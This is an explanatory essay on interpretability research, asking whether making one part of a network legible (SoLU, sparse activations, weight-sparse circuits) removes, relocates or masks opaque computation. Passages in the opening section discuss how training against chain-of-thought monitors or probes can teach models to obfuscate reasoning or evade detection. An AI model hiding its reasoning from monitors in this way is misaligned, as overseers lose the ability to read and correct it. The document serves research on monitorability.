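# When making one part of a neural network legible moves hidden computation elsewhere

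## Legible parts, opaque computation and three possible outcomes

Training sets a neural network's behaviour by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and the finished network may translate a sentence or recognise a face without its developers knowing how. Researchers can study the network as it is or change it to make it easier to understand. For example, they swap one component for another, penalise activity that people find hard to interpret, force the computation through concepts with human names, or reward a model for writing out reasoning that a supervisor can follow. A *legibility intervention* is any change to a model, its training or its description that is meant to let people or an automatic monitor read some part of the model.

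Many of these interventions make the part they target easier to read. But the network's output depends on all its parts, and computation that a penalty removes from one part may continue in another. Sometimes the computation stays where it was and only the legibility score changes.

### What there is to read

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The outputs are *activations*. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. A *neuron* is one position in the list of activations, at a layer where the nonlinear function acts on each position separately. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its variables, whose meanings a reader must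 know to make sense of a line of code.

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones wrote. Transformers also contain *LayerNorm*, an operation that rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. Dividing every number in the list by ten doesn't change LayerNorm's result, which matters when legibility is measured by the size of the activations.

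A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, such as the text being in German or a number counting people. Neurons often respond to more than one feature, which makes them hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues call these neurons *polysemantic* and give the example of one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The explanation they favour is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Sharing causes only a little interference because most features are absent from most inputs. If this explanation is right, polysemantic neurons help the network do its task, and a researcher who eliminates them from one layer removes something useful.

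The oldest way to read a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it and look for what they have in common. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction is one feature. All of these methods miss some of what the model computes. *Opaque computation* is computation that affects the output but that the reading method in use does not reveal. Opacity therefore depends on the method, and a better probe can make the same computation readable without changing the model.

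Newer models called reasoning models also produce text that people can read, a *chain of thought* written before the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The text is *load-bearing* if the answer causally depends on it, so that corrupting the text changes the answer.

### Training with a penalty on one channel

Training usually means *gradient descent*. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network does its task. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. *Reinforcement learning* suits tasks with no correct answer to copy. The model produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

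A legibility intervention in training adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × illegibility of channel *c*

(Reinforcement learning subtracts the extra term from the reward instead.) A *channel* is any place that can carry information to the output, such as a neuron, a small activation, a concept score or a token of text. λ sets how much readability counts relative to the task. For example, in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) builds transformers in which certain values *v* must lie between 0 and 1, and adds a penalty of 0.003 × *v*(1 − *v*). The penalty is zero when a value is exactly 0 or 1 and peaks at one half, so it favours units that indicate "present" or "absent" over units with intermediate values.

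Changes of architecture loosely fit the same framework. They make some illegible forms of computation impossible or difficult from the start, as if λ were very large. For a monitor that grades chains of thought, *c* is the text and the illegibility score is the grade the monitor assigns.

The task loss depends only on the network's answer, and the penalty applies only to *c*. Any change that lowers the score at *c* without raising the task loss therefore lowers the total loss, regardless of its effect on the rest of the network.

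### Removal, relocation and masking

An improved score at *c* can reflect three outcomes. In *removal*, the model has stopped doing the opaque computation or now does it in readable form. In *relocation*, *c* has become readable, but another part now does the opaque computation. In *masking*, the score has improved, but the opaque computation still happens at *c*. One intervention can produce a mixture of these outcomes.

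Minimising a simple loss can be enough to move computation from one unit to another. Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, must sum to 6, and the loss includes 0.02h₁² + 0.02h₂², the sort of mild penalty on large values that training often includes. The best split is (3, 3), where the penalty is 0.36. Suppose researchers then find h₁ hard to interpret and add a penalty of 0.2|h₁|. Substituting h₂ = 6 − h₁ and setting the derivative of the total to zero gives 0.08h₁ = 0.04, so the new optimum is (0.5, 5.5). The output is still 6, but h₁ is now close to zero, and a researcher who watched only that unit would report a success. The quadratic penalty has risen to 0.61 and the new penalty adds 0.10, for a total of 0.71, compared with 0.96 at (3, 3).

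How much computation moves to the second unit depends on how heavily the objective weights that unit's activity. If that weight is ten times as large, giving a term of 0.2h₂², the split before the penalty is about (5.45, 0.55). The same penalty of 0.2|h₁| then shifts it only to (5, 1).

Without the second unit, the computation cannot move elsewhere. If the sum is fixed at 6, h₁ stays at 6 and the network incurs the full penalty of 1.2. If the task instead tolerates error, say with a loss of (h₁ − 6)², the penalty lowers h₁ from 5.88 to 5.78, and the answer gets slightly worse. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.2 to 12 reduces h₁ to zero. This is removal, but an undesirable kind, because the network no longer performs the task.

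The better kind of removal needs a readable channel that can take over the computation. *Concept-based sidechannel models* are classifiers that predict from human-named concepts and from an extra, unnamed channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) penalised reliance on the unnamed channel, which shifted weight towards the named concepts. Users could choose how much accuracy to give up for this shift by adjusting the strength of the penalty. This matches the two-unit example with the penalty on the other unit, so the computation still moves, but into the part that people can read.

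Real networks can do the same task with different internal layouts. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), small networks trained with and without standard penalties all scored above 90% accuracy. Deleting the 40 most important neurons reduced the penalised networks to chance accuracy, while a network trained without a penalty still scored 50%. The penalties were unrelated to legibility, but they changed how the networks distributed the work among their neurons. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives a weaker hint, using the same *v*(1 − *v*) term as Oskin at the same strength. The measurements behind its comparison of activation functions agreed between models trained with and without the term, but the models delivered context at different depths in the network.

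Masking is even simpler. Suppose a unit has activation 4 and the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 0.5, which gives a contribution of 2. Dividing the activation by 10 and multiplying the weight by 10 gives 0.4 × 5, which is also 2. Doing this for every penalised activation reduces a penalty on their size tenfold without changing the function the network computes. If a LayerNorm directly follows the activations, the weights don't even need to grow, because the LayerNorm undoes the shrinking.

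People who train sparse autoencoders have to guard against this. Their usual loss adds the squared error of the reconstruction to λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values, the L1 penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that scaling the activations down and the decoder weights up can make the penalty arbitrarily small without increasing sparsity, since the same number of activations remain nonzero. The standard fix is to keep each dictionary direction at length one. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) describes an alternative that multiplies each activation by the length of its direction before penalising it, so shrinking the activation tenfold and stretching the direction tenfold leaves the penalty unchanged. The ambiguity in scale also makes comparisons between trained dictionaries unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders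 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that setting a feature to 1 in two different dictionaries may not be an equally strong intervention.

Oskin makes the same point about transformers: a penalty on an unbounded value "is rescaled away". Oskin bounds the values so that people can read each one as the degree to which some feature is present, and this also keeps a penalty on their size from being rescaled away. The bounded version then failed in another way. Averaged over many inputs, *v*(1 − *v*) equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of *v*, where μ is its mean. That average is zero both for a unit that switches cleanly between 0 and 1 and for a unit stuck at 0. Training mostly produced stuck units. Only 2% of the bounded values in the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers that move information between tokens, were still decisive and responsive to the input.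 Perplexity (lower is better) on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, rose to 240, from 153 for the same model without the penalty on those layers.

Judged only by its crispness score, that model looked excellent. The computation in those units had stopped and the model was worse for it, so this was not masking. To repair this, Oskin added a second penalty on any unit whose variance falls too low, which raised the share of live, decisive values to 25% and lowered perplexity to 144. Letting each unit also learn how far to behave like an ordinary neuron raised the share to 78%, with quality on a par with a conventional model. These models are small, at 125 million parameters, and each was trained only once, but they are decent evidence that a legibility penalty need not ruin a network.

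It is harder to judge whether they show removal. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) constrains what a unit detects but deliberately leaves free what it writes to the residual stream, because the opposite choice had failed. When attention units' output had to decode to words, the units collapsed into constants that reproduced overall word frequencies. But what a unit writes is also harder to read than what it detects. In the model with 78% live detectors, only 38.7% wrote something that decoded to a nameable category. We can't tell from these counts whether the penalty pushed any computation into the unconstrained output or whether it would have been there anyway.

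Good task performance does not show which outcome occurred either, because performance holds up whether the hidden computation is relocated, masked, or removed by putting it into readable form. Distinguishing these outcomes requires measurements outside the treated channel, which tests for displacement provide.

### How far the claim goes

Some writers hold that using an interpretability method in training always ends badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or on the technique that reads the process, because otherwise "you are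 training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". A commenter in the forum thread *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* extends the argument to subtler methods, saying that the selection pressure will go into the parts that nobody understands.

The *strong claim* is the generalisation that legibility interventions always relocate opaque computation. It goes further than these writers do, because their arguments are about training against a detector, not about other interventions such as changing the activation function. Even for that training, Yudkowsky's fuller statement is that it optimises partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts the same split and still tentatively concludes that developers should be more open to such training. The two-unit example is a counterexample to the strong claim once the second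 unit is removed.

The *conditional claim* is that making part of a network legible moves opaque computation elsewhere if that computation still helps with the task and an unread channel is available that would raise the training loss less than incurring the penalty, doing the work readably or doing the task worse.

An example from Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* shows the importance of the reward. The company develops ways to steer training with interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the answer. In the example, a model trains on arithmetic solved in pirate-speak, but its developers want it to learn only the arithmetic. They can find the direction that represents pirate-speak and delete it from every update. According to Goodfire, this fails because the model still learns pirate-speak from the data and comes to express it in some other way.

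Goodfire also used a hallucination probe as a source of reward, but ran it on a frozen copy of the model that training could not alter. Hallucinations fell, and after billions of tokens of training the probe could still detect them in the trained model. Byrnes suggests that such setups might keep working because, if the reward cannot directly reshape the representations that the reading method examines, nothing pushes them to become unreadable. He adds in a footnote that a plan that happens to escape detection will still earn more reward, so training will reinforce it.

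A standard transformer has a limited unread channel. For each token it writes, it can perform only as many sequential steps as its layers allow, so longer reasoning has to pass through the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, relies on this limit in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) when it recommends monitoring chains of thought. Simpler reasoning can stay in the unread channel, and the brief concedes that monitoring will miss harms that need nothing more complex.

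Eight cases, starting with softmax linear units, will test both claims. The conditional claim is hard to refute, because if nothing moved, a defender can always reply that no easy channel existed. It becomes testable when someone can estimate the unread channel's capacity in advance. For chains of thought, a new measure may make this possible. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as, roughly, the longest run of computation between one readable point and the next. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a version that developers can calculate before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Across models with public weights, it mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist,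 who put the depth of the company's current frontier models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Designs that pass internal states from token to token without turning them into words could greatly increase opaque serial depth.

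## Sparse activations: the softmax linear unit

In June 2022 Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to reduce the number of polysemantic neurons in language models by replacing a single function with the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU. They found that people could make sense of many more neurons in the changed models, which performed as well as ordinary ones. They also found signs that some unreadable features had survived as small activations, which a researcher who looks only at a neuron's strongest responses will miss.

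### How SoLU favours single neurons

In many transformers the *activation function*, the nonlinear function that a feed-forward layer applies to its list of sums *x*, is GeLU, which is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, so GeLU lets large positive values through almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. It treats each neuron separately. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

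SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Softmax gives each neuron a share of a total of one, and its exponential makes most of that total go to the largest values. In the list (4, 1, 4, 1), each 4 gets a share of about 48% and each 1 gets about 2%. Multiplying the values by their shares gives roughly (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024). The larger values were 4 times the smaller ones and are now about 80 times.

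SoLU barely shrinks a feature that sits on one neuron. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), a loss of 5%. If the network spreads the feature over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1), the softmax gives each neuron a weight of ¼ and the result is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), a loss of 75%.

SoLU also distorts the response when two features that share a neuron occur together. With three other neurons at zero, it turns an input of 1 into 0.48 and an input of 2 into 1.42. Two features that each contribute 1 therefore produce a combined response about 50% larger than the sum of their separate responses. Both effects push training towards giving a feature its own neuron.

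### What the extra LayerNorm restores

With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models generally performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. One would expect this if superposition is useful and SoLU suppresses it.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, hoping to fix problems with activation scale and optimisation. Performance recovered, and at every size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the new models matched ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, although the researchers had not tuned any settings for SoLU. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA's trivia questions, and they took less than 1% longer to train.

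A short derivation shows why the LayerNorm might also have let superposition back in. LayerNorm subtracts the mean *m* of a list *v* from each number and divides by the standard deviation *s*. (Most versions then apply a learned gain and bias, which don't affect the derivation.) Multiplying the whole list by a positive number α also multiplies *m* and *s* by α, so α cancels:

(αvᵢ − αm) / (αs) = (vᵢ − m) / s

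SoLU divides every xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) by the same total, Z = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). That amounts to multiplying the list by 1/Z, and so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

The division by Z has no effect on the rest of the network. Apart from rounding, a model trained with x · exp(x) would compute the same function, and Elhage and colleagues point out that developers could train that model and switch to SoLU afterwards. But the division changes what researchers see, because they read the activations before the LayerNorm.

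The exponential still matters because it turns a ratio of 4 to 1 into 80 to 1. LayerNorm undoes the shrinking of a whole list, but not this change within a list. The table shows two inputs going through both steps, using a LayerNorm without learned gain and bias. The spread-out feature has mixed signs because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would reduce (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) to zeros.

| | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
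|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0), length 4 | (1, −1, 1, −1), length 2 |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0), length 3.79 | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), length 0.63 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), length 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1), length 2 |

After SoLU, the one-neuron feature is six times as long as the spread-out one. After LayerNorm they are equally long, because LayerNorm gives every list of four numbers a length of 2 unless the numbers are all the same. A researcher who reads the first neuron before the LayerNorm sees 3.79 for the one-neuron feature and 0.44 for the spread-out one, and would find the second far down a list of the neuron's strongest examples. The next layer receives 1.73 and 1 from that neuron, which are much closer together.

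This revival works only when no large activation is present. If both features occur together, the input is (5, −1, 1, −1), and every position of the LayerNorm's output differs by less than 0.01 from its value for the one-neuron feature alone. Elhage and colleagues suggest that their models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when the aligned features are absent.

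"Softmax Linear Units" acknowledges that the recovery in performance is circumstantial evidence for this account. LayerNorm might also have helped by making optimisation easier, which was the original reason for adding it. Measuring how much an ordinary model gains from the same extra LayerNorm would help separate the two explanations.

### The study of 660 neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, some of the researchers examined text snippets in which each neuron fired strongly. They spent one or two minutes per neuron and typically looked at 20 snippets, with tokens shaded red according to activation strength. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

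The evaluators judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). They saw the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from. In the four smaller sizes, they found about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. With 240 neurons from each type of model, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

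At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, or 20 and 25 of the 60 neurons in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, as large as the difference, so the study does not establish any gain in the largest model. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit had shrunk. Neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or something about depth or optimisation might weaken SoLU's effect.

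They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. The LayerNorm may therefore have caused some of the improvement in readability as well as reviving the suppressed features, though 60 neurons are too few to estimate how much.

One evaluator found a larger benefit than the other two, rating about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable instead of 40%. This evaluator seemed to apply a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations, which is where the hidden computation turned up.

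### The "left" and "right" neuron

Elhage and colleagues next collected examples from the whole range of activation strengths, before and after the LayerNorm. They had the strong impression that neurons that had seemed interpretable fired on many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm, especially when they fired weakly.

One researcher checked this on a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before, as the table would lead one to expect. He checked only one neuron, and he sorted the examples informally, knowing which were which, but the researchers thought the effect too striking to be a product of bias.

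Together with the performance figures, this makes SoLU a fairly good test of the conditional claim. Without the LayerNorm, SoLU suppressed useful computation and left no easy way around the suppression, and the models got worse. When the LayerNorm provided a way around it, performance recovered and small, unrelated activations appeared where the theory predicts them. There is still no direct measurement of how much of the recovered performance depends on those activations. Researchers could measure this by deleting them after the LayerNorm and checking whether performance falls to that of SoLU alone.

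The result looks like a mix of relocation and masking. Some features that might have shared neurons at full strength seem to have moved into small activations. Dividing by Z is masking in the strict sense, because it makes those activations look smaller without changing what the model computes.

Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because they now understood many more features. They had made almost no progress on the early feed-forward layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they easily found interpretable neurons, such as three that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Some of these interpretations had support beyond the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In a one-layer model, for example, a neuron seemed to fire on base64, an encoding that represents data as strings of letters and digits. Because the model had only one layer,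 the researchers could directly calculate how the neuron changed the probability of each next token. It made fragments of mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely.

However, the researchers suspected that the remaining features were essential to performance and harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could easily believe they had understood everything.

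In a note added to "Softmax Linear Units" after publication, the researchers were more pessimistic about their study. The examples that activate a neuron most show whether it responds to one thing when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped this would indicate whether it responds to one thing in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when a model is optimised for clean strong activations, as it more or less is with SoLU.

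More recent work on ordinary models supports the note. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with the features of a *transcoder*, a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer that is trained afterwards to reproduce the layer's output from its input. They used an automated test of how easily a unit's examples can be told apart from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. The model had no SoLU, so polysemantic neurons can have clean top activations even when nobody has tried to make them readable.

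### Why a sparse neuron can still be ambiguous

SoLU only encourages sparsity, but Anthropic also tried stricter versions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes several attempts to train models with sparse activations, going as far as allowing only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, because superposition requires features that are combinations of active neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

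Their explanation concerns *cross-entropy*, the loss used to train language models. For each token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it fires. Otherwise three candidates remain, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two candidates always remain, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The ambiguous neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no other neuron for its features to share.

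The reason is that a neuron with two states conveys most when it is in each state half the time. If it fires on *k* of *n* equally common features, the loss is

(k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k)

which is lowest at k = n/2. With 100 features, a neuron devoted to a single one lowers the loss by about 0.06 compared with having no neuron at all. A neuron that fires on 50 unrelated features lowers it by 0.69, roughly twelve times as much.

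Other losses do not necessarily reward ambiguity. Suppose the same one-neuron model minimises the squared error between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. In the first case the error is zero a quarter of the time and ⅔ otherwise, for an average of ½. In the second case it is always ½. The two designs have the same average error, so the clean neuron can do better if some features matter more than others.

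In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had found a way to make very small networks more monosemantic (with more neurons that respond to just one feature) without increasing the loss, by changing which of several solutions training reached. But developers train language models with cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make models trained this way fully monosemantic. They used sparse autoencoders instead, whose loss uses squared error.

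The argument depends on a shortage of neurons. If the toy model had three neurons, of which at most one could fire at a time, it could identify all four features (the fourth when no neuron fires) and bring the loss to zero. Real text may contain so many useful features that no practical model has enough neurons for them. Still, this suggests that sparsity should be combined with more neurons, and later researchers have tried this.

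### What became of activation sparsity

SoLU was not widely adopted. The 2026 survey *Understanding Large Language Models* calls SoLU transformers uncommon, and it lists working only on them as a limitation of one method for describing neurons. The broader idea of changing the activation function to make neurons easier to interpret had some early support. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported in 2023 that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automatically written explanations.

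Later tests of SoLU were less favorable. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained models on transcripts of chess games, where the true board position is always known, and measured how well individual neurons detect properties of the position. The best neuron for each property scored 0.356 on average in a GeLU model and 0.306 in a SoLU model, where 1 would be perfect detection. The gap was much larger on a related score for reconstructing the board, where GeLU scored 0.608 and SoLU 0.343. This test doesn't rely on people's impressions of the strongest examples, but it misses neurons that cleanly represent something not on the list of properties.

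SoLU may also destroy some features rather than hide them. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another, with a trained linear map in between. Feeding SoLU representations into a GeLU model always raised the loss more than the reverse, which suggests that SoLU representations contain less useful information. But a linear map can miss information stored in an unfamiliar form, and the models had only three or four layers.

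The LayerNorm does not always restore performance. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to small image classifiers. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in designs based on MobileNetV2 and V3, and by about 1% in one based on ConvNeXt. They conclude that the MobileNet designs rely heavily on interference between features. However, they applied SoLU to the output of a block of layers rather than to the neurons inside a feed-forward layer, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

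Ordinary neurons are more useful than many researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, choose a verb that agrees with its subject. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly with all the others held at their average values. This set of neurons is as compact as the feature sets from sparse autoencoders.

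Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons inside it, and this change alone made the sets about a hundred times smaller. They suggest that modern architectures may favour sparse neurons for reasons unrelated to legibility. But they say that a reasonably complete set still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

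*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) also finds that a substantial fraction of feed-forward neurons specialise in one cluster of inputs. But it counts a neuron as monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation comes from that cluster, so almost half can come from unrelated inputs.

The *mixture of experts* is one architecture that favours sparsity. A layer contains several separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, so the layer behaves like a very wide one with most of its neurons at zero. Yang and colleagues adapted this design for legibility. They used ReLU, which sets negative values to exactly zero, inside each expert, and designed the router to favour the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. In the chess test, their model scored 0.428 for detecting properties and 0.840 for reconstruction, with a slightly lower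 loss than the GeLU model. The two models used the same number of parameters per token, but the mixture of experts had more in total.

They also tested text models with examples from every tenth of the activation range, which answers the objection to judging neurons by their strongest activations. One language model described what each neuron responded to, and then a language model used the description to predict which examples would activate it. The small version matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and a larger version beat it. In their preliminary chess experiments, the sparsest models did not always have the most interpretable neurons.

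In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) test width and sparsity more directly. They observe that SoLU's smaller activations can mask polysemantic neurons without eliminating them, and use a hard limit instead. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer and keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. The others become exactly zero, so later layers cannot rescale them.

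A language model described the contexts that most activated each of 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate that neuron. Its predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.7% for neurons from a model of the same width without the limit, so the improvement came mostly from sparsity.

Sparsity cost the model neurons. An unrestricted model with an eighth as many reached the same loss, though its neurons scored only 60.5%. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with a simple formula in which *M* is the width relative to the narrowest model and *K* is the number of neurons allowed to fire:

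loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, cutting a model's active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. That is encouraging, but the models had five layers and were trained on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Such stories may contain so few features that most can have their own neuron, and Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond models of this size.

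They then compressed one of the sparse layers into an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons by training the smaller layer to copy the sparse layer's output. Each feature of the sparse layer was spread mainly across about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the old ones. One new neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts and expressions of time. The smaller layer also had no limit on how many neurons could fire, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of width and sparsity. It does show that readable features can turn into polysemantic neurons while the layer's output stays nearly the same.

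Because the sparse layer's true units are known, the same model can also test sparse autoencoders, the method Bricken and colleagues turned to. The autoencoder's closest match to each neuron's output had an average similarity of 0.465, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average for a transcoder was 0.709. The autoencoder could reproduce the layer's output quite accurately without finding the units that produced it.

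Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small sets of neurons that could account for single predictions. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Switching off all but 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability, while switching off only those 11 left a fifth of it. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95%. These experiments switched off only feed-forward neurons, so the results could look the same even if the limit on activations had pushed opaque computation into the attention layers.

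## Sparse weights and pruned circuits

Even when only a few neurons can fire at once, each can still read from and write to every position in the residual stream, so a researcher may know what all the neurons respond to and still be unable to trace how one affects another. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers with nearly all weights at zero and then searched them for *circuits*, sets of connected parts that together perform one task. The circuits they found were small and readable. A replication a few months later found that the search can also return small, readable circuits that the model doesn't use.

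### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with eight layers, on Python code. After each step of gradient descent, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model, where almost any weight can be nonzero, and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They limited activations much less strictly, keeping the largest quarter at each location.

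Limiting the number of connections in a network discourages superposition. A concept stored on one neuron needs one set of connections, while a concept spread over ten neurons needs ten sets, which leaves fewer connections for other computations.

Much of predicting text is remembering which token tends to follow which, and Gao and colleagues handled this with a separate dense table that has one entry for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table holds about four million numbers, but each has an obvious meaning. This is the better kind of removal, because work that would have taken up opaque weights goes to a part people can read.

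### Cutting a model down to one task

To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A circuit consists of *nodes* (a neuron, one channel of an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one position of the residual stream) and *edges* (the nonzero weights that join the nodes).

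The search gives every node a switch. If the switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data, which is called *mean ablation*. The model's own weights do not change. Gradient descent adjusts only the switches, to minimise

task loss + k × number of nodes left on

where k sets how much a small circuit counts relative to a good one. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

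Whatever the target, circuits from a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell severely.

They then spent about a day working out how each of three circuits works. The one for quotation marks relies on an attention head, which compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token and copies more of the earlier token's *value* where the two match. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer supply the key and the value. The key neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and the value neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The head uses the key to find the opening mark and copies the value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, but its four main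 components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are for something other than this task.

The circuit for closing nested lists provides stronger evidence, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes. According to their reading, the model detects open brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding tokens, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among a hundred they give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. A circuit that was only an artifact of the search would be unlikely to predict new errors in the full model.

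Sparse training removed only some of the opaque computation. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Some nodes carried information in how strongly they activated, so knowing when they were active did not fully explain them.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and lower loss, but keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Training on more text lowered the loss and generally made the circuits bigger. These results fit the conditional claim, which predicts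 that a network with few unread channels must either compute in a readable way or perform worse.

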